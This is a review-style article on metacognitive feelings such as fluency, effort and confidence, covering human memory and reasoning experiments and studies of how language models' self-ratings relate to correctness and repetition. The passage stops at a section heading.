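# Reported feelings of difficulty and comfort as signs of being right, in people and in language models

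## How a feeling can be a sign of being right

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Much of this monitoring takes the form of metacognitive feelings, such as the sense that a problem is easy or hard, a face is familiar, or an answer is right. People act on these feelings. A student may close the textbook when a chapter feels learned, and a witness who feels unsure may decline to pick anyone out of a lineup. Psychologists have studied how well such feelings predict success since the 1960s. Researchers now study similar questions in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which will rate their own confidence or effort when asked.

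When people are asked for the capital of France, "Paris" usually comes to mind at once, and that speed is a good sign. In *Easy comes, easy goes?*, the psychologist Asher Koriat (2008) cites evidence that quick answers are more often correct than slow ones, and that people also feel surer of them. But when asked for the capital of Australia, many people think of "Sydney" just as fast and feel just as sure, though the capital is Canberra, so they can't tell from the feeling alone which answer is right. Koriat's chapter in *The Wiley Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making* (Keren and Wu, 2015) uses the Australian example to illustrate a deceptive question, one that brings mostly wrong information to mind.

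In psychology, fluency is the ease or speed with which someone perceives, recalls or works something out. A self-rating is the number or phrase a person gives for a metacognitive feeling, or the number a language model prints when a user asks how hard a task was. The term doesn't imply that a model feels anything, and one can test whether models' ratings correlate with correct answers without settling that question.

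### Reading a memory or inferring its strength

Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, asked what people base their judgments of learning on. A judgment of learning is an estimate, made just after studying something, of the chance of recalling it later. The simplest answer is the direct-access view, which holds that studying leaves a memory trace and that learners detect its strength and judge accordingly. On this view, judgments are accurate because they depend on the same trace as recall. In his chapter for Keren and Wu, Koriat traces a parallel idea about the feeling of knowing, the sense before an answer comes that one could produce or recognise it. Hart proposed in 1965 that people have a monitor that inspects memory and detects whether the missing word is there.

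Koriat rejected direct access. On his cue-utilization theory, people cannot read the strength of a trace and have to infer it from cues, a cue being any information from which someone infers how well they have done or will do. He sorted the cues into three classes:

- **Intrinsic cues** are properties of the material that make it look easy or hard. Thirty people whom Koriat asked to guess how many learners out of 100 would remember a given word pair put "cow–milk" at 99 and "citizen–fox" at 22.
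- **Extrinsic cues** concern the conditions of study and what the learner did, such as the number of times a pair appeared or whether the learner formed a mental image of it.
- **Mnemonic cues** are internal signs that arise from the processing itself, such as how quickly the answer came or how familiar the question seemed.

Koriat's first experiment shows why he thought direct access must be wrong. Thirty-two Hebrew-speaking undergraduates studied 50 word pairs for five seconds each. After each pair, they rated their chance of recalling the second word when shown the first, from 0 to 100 percent, and they were tested after the whole list. Half of the students then studied the same list again and took a second test. Their recall rose by 30 percentage points, but their judgments rose by only 16. By contrast, across all the students, recall was 29 points higher for easy pairs than for hard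 ones, and the judgments were 35 points higher. If the students had been reading off trace strength, their judgments should have reflected the benefit of repetition about as fully as the benefit of an easy pair. Koriat found the same discounting of extrinsic factors in three further experiments, in which he repeated the list up to four times, repeated single pairs within a list, or varied how long each pair stayed on the screen.

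The argument has a gap. Learners usually make their judgment while the item is still in working memory, the small store of immediately available information, but the test that scores the judgment comes later and draws on long-term memory. Someone could therefore judge the strength of the working-memory trace quite accurately and still predict badly. Krasnoff and Souza (2024) tested this possibility in *I remember it now, so I'll remember it later*. In their first experiment, 30 students saw coloured objects in sequences of two or four, predicted how well they would remember each object's colour in a later test, and then reproduced the colours straight away. After 200 objects they took the long-term test. Shorter sequences improved immediate performance and made no difference to long-term performance, yet students had predicted that they would remember more from the sequences of two. The pattern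 held when the objects appeared all at once, when there was no immediate test, and when word pairs replaced the objects.

This revives a form of direct access, but it changes less than it seems to about when to trust a feeling. The students were predicting their long-term memory, but they apparently consulted working-memory strength, which had no bearing on long-term memory in this experiment. Working-memory strength was therefore a poor cue, whether or not they perceived it directly. Krasnoff and Souza say their experiments do not show whether cue-utilization theory is adequate, and they ask only that researchers consider the two accounts side by side. The review *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* finds some support for direct access in brain imaging, since regions active in retrieval are also active when people judge their learning, but concludes that most of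 the evidence favours inference.

### Judging from experience and judging from belief

A cue can affect a judgment in two ways. A learner who sees a word pair for the second time may raise their estimate of how well they will remember it because they believe repetition helps memory. This judgment is called information-based, since it comes from a belief about the task. The learner may also read the pair faster the second time, so that it feels easier and they raise the estimate without thinking about repetition. A judgment like this, which comes from how one's own processing went, is called experience-based.

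Koriat's chapter for Keren and Wu distinguishes information-based judgments from experience-based ones. In an information-based judgment, a person deliberately weighs specific beliefs. An experience-based judgment relies on all-purpose signals such as fluency, which have no propositional content and are by-products of doing the task. The person draws the inference from these signals largely unconsciously. For example, someone who wants to know how hard an anagram will be for other people can try to solve it and notice how that goes. If the solution is printed alongside, they can no longer have the experience of solving it and must rely on theories about what makes anagrams hard.

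People can hold a correct belief and fail to use it when making a judgment. Koriat and his co-workers found in 2004 that learners predicted they would recall about as many words whether they expected the test immediately, in a week or in a year, even though people know that memories fade. Learners took forgetting into account when the experimenters asked how many words they would forget instead of how many they would recall. The wording of a question can therefore determine which cues people use to answer it, which makes it harder to treat a self-rating as a plain measurement.

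With practice, people appear to rely less on belief and more on experience. In the 1997 experiment, the correlation between a student's judgments and the rated difficulty of the pairs fell from .54 to .46 when the student studied the same list a second time. It did not fall for students who received a new list. Koriat took this as a sign that the students had begun to rely on their own experience with each pair. He could not rule out that they had used the same internal cue throughout and only its causes had changed, though he thought this explanation fitted the data less well.

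### Cue validity and cue utilization

If judgments are inferences, their accuracy depends on both cue validity, which is how strongly a cue is related to being correct, and cue utilization, which is how strongly the cue influences the judgment. The two can vary separately. Both ideas come from Egon Brunswik, a twentieth-century psychologist who compared cues to a lens through which people see something they cannot observe directly. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the height of a skyscraper from its number of floors and the size of its neighbours. Brunswik called the resulting correlation between judgment and truth "achievement".

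For a single cue the three correlations obey a simple identity. Let J be the judgment, C the cue and A accuracy, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

r(J, A) = r(J, C) × r(C, A) + e × √[(1 − r(J, C)²) × (1 − r(C, A)²)]

The first term is utilization times validity. The second covers everything the cue misses. It uses e, the correlation between the errors of two straight-line fits, one predicting the judgment from the cue and the other predicting accuracy from the cue. The formula is the one-cue case of the lens model equation, which Scholten and colleagues state for any number of cues.

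Suppose a person's confidence correlates 0.8 with the speed of the answer, and speed correlates 0.5 with being correct. If nothing else contributes, confidence correlates 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 with being correct. Even someone whose confidence followed speed perfectly would reach only 0.5. The parts of confidence and correctness that speed doesn't explain may also correlate with each other. This leftover correlation is multiplied by √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.52 and added to 0.40, so the total could lie anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. In practice the leftover correlation tends to be small. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, quote an average of .08, which would raise 0.40 to 0.44. But that average comes from studies in which judges such as physicians and loan officers typically worked from several recorded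 cues. A researcher who has recorded only response time should expect more to be left over, including any valid information that the person has and the researcher does not.

Effort normally lowers confidence and goes with mistakes, so both correlations are negative and their product is positive. Deceptive questions reverse validity but leave utilization unchanged. Speed still raises confidence, but the fast answer is now usually wrong. With a utilization of 0.8 and a validity of −0.5, the product is −0.40. Koriat found this pattern in 1995 with the feeling of knowing. On deceptive questions that people had failed to answer, a stronger feeling of knowing went with worse performance on a later recognition test.

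People can also use a cue that has almost no validity. For example, learners expect to remember words better when the words are printed in large type. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions*, a 2026 paper, lists perceptual clarity as another such cue for judgments of learning. It contrasts these cues with the concreteness, emotional charge and familiarity of words, which are associated with later recall.

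A cue's validity therefore depends on the setting. In a study by Nelson and Dunlosky that Krasnoff and Souza describe, judgments of learning made right after study correlated 0.38 with later recall, while those made after a delay correlated 0.9. Koriat argues that both factors in the product change. Right after study, learners go by how easily they took the pair in. Later they go by how easily the second word comes back, which is closer to what the test requires and predicts recall much better. Krasnoff and Souza accept the improvement but would attribute it to people drawing on long-term memory instead of working memory after the delay.

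### Scoring ratings against answers

Correlations suit the theory, but researchers usually score self-ratings in other ways, and the choice of score affects what they conclude. They can measure discrimination, also called resolution in the memory literature, which is whether right answers get better ratings than wrong ones. In *New improved gamma*, Higham and Higham (2018) describe perfect discrimination on a six-point confidence scale as giving every right answer a 6 and every wrong answer a 1.

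The most common measure of discrimination in work on language models is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Tied scores count as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

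Suppose someone answers ten questions and rates the effort each one took. The six right answers have ratings of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6, and the four wrong answers have ratings of 3, 5, 6 and 8. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 6 × 4 = 24 comparisons. Higher effort should signal a mistake, so a comparison counts as correct when the wrong answer has the higher rating.

| Effort on the wrong answer | Right answers with less effort | Ties | Right answers with more effort |
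|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 3 | 3 |

The AUROC is (18 + 1.5) / 24 = 0.81. An analyst who treated high effort as a sign of being right would get 0.19 from the same data. Analysts usually avoid this by reversing the sign of effort before scoring, as *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) did with the effort ratings of language models.

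Memory researchers have more often used the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, which is the number of comparisons that go the right way minus the number that go the wrong way, divided by the sum of the two. Here that is (18 − 3) / (18 + 3) = 0.71. Gamma runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation, so its values are not comparable with AUROC values. It also leaves out ties, and a coarse rating scale produces many of them. Counting the three ties here in the denominator would lower the result from 0.71 to 0.63. *Building metamemorial knowledge over time* also lists the complaints that gamma ignores how far apart two ratings are and that it varies a good deal between two halves of the same test.

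The AUROC also depends on whether researchers pool everyone's predictions or calculate it for each person and average the results. In one study in the 2025 paper *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, 106 people made 954 predictions and rated their confidence in each. Their pooled AUROC was 0.58, and their average was 0.68. Pooling can lower the AUROC because a bold person may rate a doubtful answer higher than a cautious person rates their best one. ChatGPT's AUROC was 0.75 pooled and 0.79 averaged, and Google's Gemini's was 0.58 pooled and 0.63 averaged.

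Calibration is a separate property, namely how closely the success rate that a rating implies matches the actual one. Steyvers and Peters give the standard case: someone who reports 75 percent confidence over many questions is well calibrated if 75 percent of those answers are correct. A person can discriminate well and be badly calibrated, and training can even push the two in opposite directions. In the 1997 experiment, the students who studied one list twice got better at telling which pairs they would recall, with gamma rising from .58 to .67. Over the same two rounds their average underconfidence grew from about 5 percentage points to about 18. (Gamma rose nearly as much for students who got a fresh list, so Koriat put that particular gain down to general experience with the task.)

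Unlike a confidence percentage, an effort rating such as 4 out of 10 implies a success rate only after someone chooses a conversion. In the worked example, the average effort is 4.2 and 60 percent of the answers are right. If a rating of 1 means certain success and 10 means certain failure, with even steps between, the ratings imply 64 percent and look well calibrated. If 10 instead means a 50 percent chance of success, they imply 82 percent and look overconfident. The AUROC is 0.81 under both conversions. Whether effort ratings seem better or worse calibrated than confidence ratings therefore depends partly on the conversion.

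### How a language model produces a self-rating

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single digits. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces both answers and self-ratings this way. To get a self-rating, the experimenter adds a request after the answer, such as a request to rate effort from 1 to 10. The model continues the text with a number, which depends on the question, the answer and the wording of the request. Some researchers use that number directly. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, instead averaged the digits 0 to 9, weighting each by its probability, which gives a finer measurement than any single digit. Another method uses the probability of the answer's own tokens as the model's confidence, without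 asking for a rating. Steyvers and Peters report that this measure generally distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

The procedure does not guarantee that the number reflects how the answer came about. The model might produce a plausible rating on request by rereading the question and answer as an outsider would. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this possibility for confidence, mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. They examined the model's internal state at the line break directly after the answer. This state cannot reflect a later request because the model processes text strictly from left to right. When they copied the state from a question with low stated confidence into the same position for a question with high stated confidence, the stated confidence fell, although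 the question and answer had not changed. Blocking the model's final step from directly accessing the question and answer had hardly any effect. The model seems to form its confidence as the answer ends and retrieve it when the request arrives.

The same experiments bear on whether stated confidence is a kind of fluency. The closest thing to fluency in a model is the probability it gave to the tokens of its own answer. Measures of that probability explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal state after the answer explained 38 percent. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Even with this extra information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average token probability alone, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

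Other self-ratings may not work like confidence, so a rating of pleasantness needs its own evidence. Martorell and Bianchi asked eight smaller models how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, and compared the ratings with internal measures of the same four states. Where rating and measure were reliably related, the measure taken before the request for a rating explained on average 2.0 percent of the variation in the ratings, and the measure taken after it explained 13.6 percent. Asking for a rating shifted the internal measures, and a neutral request about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much. These ratings were about moods, not correctness, and the two teams used different methods, so the results do not contradict each other.

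Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, surveyed this research and found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. For both people and models, one can ask more narrowly whether a rating predicts correctness and which cues it comes from. Showing that a rating predicts correctness reveals little about its cues. Koriat notes that one person's judgments of learning predict another person's recall moderately well, presumably because the same pairs look hard to both. A model's rating could similarly have a respectable AUROC because it goes down whenever a question looks difficult, even if it reflects nothing about how the model produced that particular answer.

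## Ease of reading, recall and repetition

People tend to expect to remember what was easy to learn. *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition* (Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson, 2006) tests this expectation, measuring ease by how long people chose to spend on each item.

### Study time and later recall

Twenty students at the University of Haifa studied 60 Hebrew word pairs, spending as long as they liked on each. After studying each pair, they predicted how well they would recall it, and the experimenters tested them about four months later. The table splits each student's pairs at that student's median study time.

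| | Pairs studied briefly | Pairs studied longer |
|---|---|---|
| Average study time | 4.8 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Predicted recall | 67.6% | 43.9% |
| Actual recall | 10.9% | 3.9% |

The students expected to do worse on the pairs they had studied longest, and they did. The gamma correlation with study time was −.42 for predicted recall and −.22 for actual recall, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. The second experiment tested students within minutes and gave a clearer result. They recalled 63 percent of the pairs they had studied briefly and 47 percent of the others.

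When experimenters set the study time, longer exposure generally improves both recall and predictions. When students set it themselves, they spend longer on the pairs they find harder, but the extra time doesn't make up for the difficulty. Koriat and colleagues call this data-driven effort. They cite a study by Bahrick and Phelps, who had people restudy Spanish words until they could recall every one. Eight years later, people recalled about 14 percent of the words they had learned in one or two rounds and about 2 percent of those that had taken eleven or more.

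Study time still correlated −.24 with students' predictions after Koriat and colleagues controlled for other people's ratings of each pair's difficulty, which suggests that students weren't just noticing which pairs looked hard. In his 2008 experiments, Koriat paired unrelated words at random for each student, so that few pairs were easier for everyone. Longer study still went with worse recall. In one of these experiments, students went through the same list four times, with a test after each round. In the first round, they already gave lower predictions to pairs they had studied longer, although study time was not yet reliably related to recall. By the fourth round, gamma between study time and recall had reached −.58.

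Longer study can go with higher or lower predictions of recall, depending on why people studied longer. When Koriat and colleagues offered larger rewards for some pairs, students studied those pairs longer and expected to recall them better. Among pairs with the same reward, students still predicted worse recall for the ones they studied longer. Koriat, Nussinson and Ackerman (2014) then led learners to attribute differences in study time to either the material's difficulty or the learner's goals. This changed how study time related to predictions, even when learners were judging someone else's study time. A high effort rating is therefore ambiguous unless one knows why the person worked hard.

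### Recognition speed and real-world quantities

Ease can also carry information about the outside world. Large cities appear in the news more often than small ones, and people recognise names faster when they have come across them often. Someone who recognises two city names could therefore guess that the name they recognised faster belongs to the larger city. *Fluency Heuristic* (Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues, 2008) tested how well this rule works.

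They showed 160 students names from five domains and timed how long the students took to say whether they recognised each one. For every two names that a student recognised, with times at least 100 milliseconds apart, they checked whether the faster name had the higher value:

validity = right inferences / (right inferences + wrong inferences)

Recognition speed was a real but fairly weak cue. Its validity, where chance is .50, was .66 for the populations of American cities and .58 for both the revenues of German companies and the record sales of music artists. The wealth of billionaires and the earnings of athletes fell within that range. Doubling these values and subtracting 1 converts them to gamma, which gives .32 for cities and .16 for companies and artists.

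To use the cue, people must also notice the differences in speed. In a second study, 120 students said which of two names they had recognised faster. They were right about three-quarters of the time when the difference exceeded 100 milliseconds, and close to chance when it was smaller. For cities, large differences were also more informative, with a validity of .71 for the larger half of the differences and .55 for the smaller half.

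For music artists, students' sense of which name came faster predicted sales only 52 percent of the time, hard to distinguish from chance. Yet in a third study, 68 percent of students' guesses about artists' sales favoured the name they recognised faster. That figure alone doesn't prove that they relied on speed, since people also tend to know more about famous artists. In a fourth study, Hertwig and colleagues manipulated fluency directly, and people's inferences followed it.

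### The font-size illusion

In *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, Rhodes and Castel (2008) showed 20 students nouns in either 18-point or 48-point type. The students predicted how likely they were to recall each word and later wrote down all the words they could remember. Their predictions were 12 percentage points higher for the large words, but they recalled large and small words equally well. Font size had a gamma correlation of .39 with predictions and .03 with recall.

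Rhodes and Castel then tried to eliminate the effect. The table gives the average predicted chance of recall in five of their experiments. Font size did not reliably affect actual recall in any of them.

| What the students did | 18-point | 48-point | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied single words | 48.6% | 60.8% | 12.2 |
| Studied and took a test on two lists in turn | 36.3% | 42.7% | 6.4 |
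| Studied related and unrelated word pairs | 48.6% | 52.0% | 3.5 |
| Studied words after a warning to ignore size | 44.4% | 48.0% | 3.6 |
| Predicted forgetting (subtracted from 100) | 44.8% | 58.8% | 14.0 |

In the forgetting experiment, students gave large words lower ratings, which rules out the simple explanation that people match big words with big numbers. When students saw word pairs, they relied heavily on a much better cue, whether the two words were related, but font size still had a small effect.

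Rhodes and Castel told students that earlier research had found no effect of font size on memory, and asked them to keep this in mind when predicting their recall. Afterwards, 37 of the 54 students said that size had not affected their predictions. Yet they had rated large words about 3 points higher than small ones, compared with 4 points for the students who said size had affected them. The students' reports were therefore a poor guide to which cues they had used.

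Detailed feedback has not worked much better. In *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf (2026) ran four experiments in which people studied and recalled three different lists of words. After each list, some participants saw every word with their prediction and whether they had recalled it, grouped by font size. In the last two experiments, some also read an explanation of how the illusion arises. Neither kind of feedback removed the illusion. It shrank from list to list in three of the experiments, but just as much for people who had no feedback.

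### Felt ease or beliefs about fonts

Rhodes and Castel think large words seem more memorable because they feel easier to read. Students rated large words as easier to read than small ones. In another experiment, Rhodes and Castel printed half of the words in alternating capitals, such as "PiAnO", which are awkward to read at any size. Students predicted they would remember large words better than small ones when the words were printed normally, but not when they were in alternating capitals. If students had responded to size alone, it should have raised their predictions for both. But the strange lettering may have distracted them from size, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of felt ease from the effect of size.

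The rival explanation is that people believe large print makes words memorable, perhaps because it signals importance, as headlines do, so no feeling of ease is needed. *How Much Do Metamemory Beliefs Contribute to the Font-Size Effect* compared people's predictions based on their beliefs about font size with their word-by-word judgments. Font size affected the belief-based predictions more, both in the paper's two experiments and in a reanalysis of earlier data. Beliefs are therefore strong enough to produce the whole illusion. This doesn't prove that they do, because someone judging a particular word can also use its meaning and familiarity, and these cues could weaken the effect of font size whatever its cause.

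A more direct approach is to change the belief. In *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically*, researchers led one group to believe that people remember easily read words better, and another group to believe the opposite. Large type raised predictions of recall by an average of 0.58 standard deviations in the first group and 0.05 in the second. Beliefs clearly mattered, but if they were the only influence, the second group should have expected to remember the small words better, and it did not. The researchers concluded that ease affects predictions both through beliefs and without them. Another possible explanation is that the new belief was too weak to overcome an old one.

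Su, Li and colleagues (2018), in *How font size affects judgments of learning*, measured ease and beliefs in the same experiment, using the time people chose to spend on each word to measure ease. They concluded that font size affects these judgments through people's beliefs about how easily they process particular words, while their general beliefs about fonts and memory make the effect stronger or weaker. If so, the two explanations overlap, since a person can hold beliefs about ease itself. The evidence as a whole favours a mixture in which beliefs explain much of the effect, but it is uncertain how much felt ease alone explains.

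### Quick answers and familiar statements

Experimenters can also make an answer come to mind quickly, whether or not it is right. In experiments that Kelley and Lindsay published in 1993, people read a list of words before taking a general-knowledge test. The list included correct answers to some of the questions and plausible wrong answers to others. On the test, people gave answers from the list more quickly, more often and with more confidence, even when those answers were wrong. Because the speed came partly from reading the list, it was a poorer guide than usual to whether an answer was right.

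A fast answer may show that someone knows a fact well, but it doesn't mean they will remember giving it. Koriat describes a study in which Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz asked people general-knowledge questions and had them predict whether they would later recall each answer without seeing the question again. The faster people had answered, the more confident they were of recalling the answer, but the higher their predictions, the worse their recall.

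Repetition also makes people more likely to believe a statement. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported this truth effect in 1977. College students rated how valid a set of statements seemed in three sessions two weeks apart, with some statements repeated in later sessions and others shown only once. Students gave the repeated statements higher ratings, whether they were true or false (recounted in Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026, *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*). Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies found the effect both when a statement's rating was compared with its own earlier rating and when repeated statements were compared with new ones. The effect was larger in the second comparison. Later researchers found that repetition can increase belief even in claims that contradict what people know.

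Repeated statements are usually thought to seem truer because they are easier to process, and people take the ease as a sign of truth. Some of the best support for this explanation comes from experiments without repetition. Rhodes and Castel cite one by Reber and Schwarz, in which people were more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the colour of the print made them easy to read. Schwarz (2018) argues that people are more sensitive to their feelings than to where the feelings come from. A reader may therefore notice that a statement is easy to read without realising that the colour is the reason.

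### Why the same cue can help and mislead

How well ease indicates that someone is right depends on what causes it, which differs between settings. Imagine 200 statements, half of them true, that someone might have heard before.

| Setting | True statements heard before | False statements heard before | Chance that a familiar statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful sources repeat true claims more often | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 67% |
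| An experimenter repeats claims at random | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 50% |
| Rumours spread more than corrections | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 33% |

Someone who judges truth by familiarity does well in the first setting, gains nothing in the second and does badly in the third, even though the feeling may be the same in all three.

The second row describes most experiments on illusions. Rhodes and Castel assigned font sizes without regard to how memorable the words were, so size could be a valid cue only if it affected memory, and they found no such effect. Such experiments show that people use a cue, but not how often it misleads them in ordinary life. The study-time experiments measured something closer to natural validity, because how long students studied each pair depended on how difficult they found it.

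Wänke and Hansen (2015) think relying on fluency may be rational, because fluency gives people information about the structure of their environment. Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013) doubt that people would have come to rely on it so often if it were generally misleading. That argument is plausible, but it assumes that fluency is usually valid, and direct measurements of this are scarce. Hertwig and colleagues (2008) found hardly any systematic measurements, and they chose the five domains for their own because they expected recognition speed to be informative there.

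People also seem to learn how to interpret ease. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013) list liking, fame, truth, fairness and the value of stocks among the judgments that ease can influence, and people cannot tell from ease alone which of these to infer. The psychologist Christian Unkelbach tested whether training can reverse the interpretation. In his 2006 experiments, people practised a recognition task in which old items, which they had seen before, were hard to read and new items were easy to read. In the test that followed, they were more likely to call an item old when it was hard to read. In 2007 he tested judgments of truth. After training in which easily read statements tended to be false, people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. The training had varied the colour of the print, not repetition, so they had apparently learned something about ease in general.

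Experience can also teach people that ease is uninformative. In *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations* (Esser, Lustig and Haider, 2022), people practised pressing keys in a repeating sequence. In some blocks the signals came at a steady rhythm, which felt fluent, and in others the timing was irregular. In the later test, a steady rhythm helped people distinguish old sequences from new ones without making them more inclined to call a sequence familiar, perhaps because small differences in their own performance were easier to notice. Children appear to learn about speed over a longer period. *The role of metacognitive experience* (Kolloff, Ger and Roebers, 2025) describes earlier work in which 8-year-olds came to base their confidence on response speed more consistently over a year, until they resembled 10-year-olds.

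These results seem to conflict with the font-size experiments, in which three rounds of detailed feedback had little effect. One possible reason is that Unkelbach gave people a strong pattern to learn, whereas people in the font experiments had to discover from their own patchy recall that there was no pattern. People can change how they interpret ease, but telling them that a cue is worthless is often not enough.

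### Repeated statements in language models

In September 2026, Bouleimen and colleagues reported a test of whether repetition makes language models rate claims as truer. They knew of only one earlier direct test, by Griffin and colleagues in 2023, which used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that is no longer in service. That model rated repeated statements as truer, but not as more important, interesting or cheerful. The other ratings help show whether the effect is specific to truth, since familiarity can also make people like things more in general (the mere exposure effect).

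Bouleimen and colleagues told each model to act as a Twitter user and showed it five feeds of four tweets. One statement, such as "Ladybirds can start fires", appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 tweets appeared once each. The model chose whether to share each tweet, comment on it or ignore it. In the same conversation, it then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a scale of 1 to 7. It rated truth, importance, interest and cheerfulness in separate runs. The researchers used 100 statements, each with ten different sets of surrounding tweets, and collected 336,000 ratings from four small models.

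The table shows how much higher the models rated repeated statements than new ones, in points on the seven-point scale.

| Rating | Gemma 3 4B (Google) | Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
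| Cheerfulness | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma showed a genuine truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. Repetition raised all of Qwen's ratings, importance most of all, so they attribute its result to mere exposure. Llama rated repeated claims as slightly truer but lower on everything else. GPT-5 nano's truth ratings did not change, and it rated repeated claims as less interesting.

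The conclusion about Gemma is less secure than it looks. Gemma's importance and cheerfulness ratings also rose considerably, so the effect was not specific to truth, though it may have been strongest there. In a simpler analysis, the researchers estimated the change for a statement that Gemma would have rated a neutral 4 when new. With more randomness in the model's output, the rating rose by 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance; with less randomness, it rose by 0.92 and 0.82. So the clear gap between truth and importance in the table may depend partly on how highly Gemma rated the statements to begin with.

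In the same analysis, repetition raised ratings most for the claims Gemma had initially rated lowest. At the higher randomness setting, a claim that Gemma rated 2 for truth when new, meaning "probably false", would rise to about 3.6 after repetition, while a claim it rated 6 would rise only to about 6.1. The gap would shrink from 4 points to 2.5, so repetition made the model distinguish less sharply between claims it doubted and claims it accepted. The researchers classified 65 of the 100 statements as false, 25 as true, and most of the rest as matters of opinion.

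Differences between sets of surrounding tweets also accounted for about 25 percent of the variation in ratings, roughly as much as differences between the statements themselves. Repeating the same prompt gave almost identical ratings, so the 336,000 ratings provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ratings would. Larger models may behave differently.

The experiment shows that putting a claim in the conversation can change how some models rate it, but not that the claim became easier to process or that ease caused the change. When a person rates a statement for the second time, the page looks the same as it would for a new statement, and the difference is in their memory. When a model rates a repeated statement, the earlier copies are still in its input, and it can use them directly like any other text.

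Ease of processing could still explain the rise in truth ratings. Language models tend to assign higher probability to text that has already appeared in the conversation, which is a rough counterpart of fluency. Researchers could record the probability a model assigns to each statement's tokens and check whether it predicts the rise. Bouleimen and colleagues did not report such a measure or ask the models how easy the statements were to process, and left the mechanism to future work.

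Several other explanations fit the results. A model might infer that many people accept a claim because it keeps appearing in a feed, which would be a response to evidence rather than to ease. Its ratings might also be consistent with its own earlier behaviour. In the sample conversation that Bouleimen and colleagues print, the model shares the repeated claim twice before rating it 5 for truth. The design also doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of seeing a claim once, because the models never rated statements that had appeared only once. Adding those ratings would show whether the later copies affected the results, and removing the model's replies from the conversation would show whether its own sharing did.

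## Rightness, effort and difficulty in human problem solving

When people face a reasoning problem, an answer often comes to mind before they have worked anything out. They then have to decide whether to accept it or keep thinking. The feeling of rightness is the sense that this first answer is correct, which arises as the answer comes to mind. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) use the term meta-reasoning for the monitoring and control of one's own reasoning. Meta-reasoning has much in common with judging one's own memory, but reasoning is more complex than remembering and takes longer.

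### The two-response method

In 2011, Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook introduced a way to measure the feeling of rightness and its effects. A person reads a problem, gives the first answer that comes to mind, and rates how likely it is to be correct. The person then sees the problem again and takes as long as they like to give a final answer. The experimenters record how long the second attempt takes (the rethinking time) and whether the answer changes.

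The method grew out of dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slower, deliberate thinking. Thompson and colleagues proposed that people deliberate more when their first answer doesn't feel right. They found that people felt surer of first answers that came quickly, and that the surer they felt, the less they reconsidered.

*Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* (Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang, 2023) found the same pattern. In its first experiment, 40 students read 48 short arguments, judged whether each conclusion followed from its premises, and rated their feeling of rightness on a seven-point scale.

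| | First answer kept | First answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Average rightness rating | 5.35 | 3.86 |
| Average rethinking time | 11.4 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

Students' feeling of rightness had an average correlation of −.44 with rethinking time. Its correlation with the time they took to begin their first response was much weaker, at −.17. Speed therefore accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in the feeling, so students must have been using other cues as well.

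*Rethinking fast and slow*, a 2016 commentary, takes the link between feelings of rightness and rethinking time as a sign that metacognition helps determine how much people deliberate. That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it. A confusing argument could lower the rightness rating and lengthen the second attempt even if the feeling didn't cause the extra thought.

Stewart and colleagues mainly wanted to know which part of a quick response makes it feel right. In half of the trials they slowed the mouse, which made entering the first answer take about three seconds longer. The average rating was 5.10 with the slow mouse and 5.12 with the normal one. Students apparently judged by how fast the answer came to mind and ignored how long it took to enter. Physical effort does seem to affect predictions about memory. Stewart and colleagues describe research in which people expected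 to remember words less well after writing them with their weaker hand, although their recall didn't suffer.

### Rightness and logical correctness

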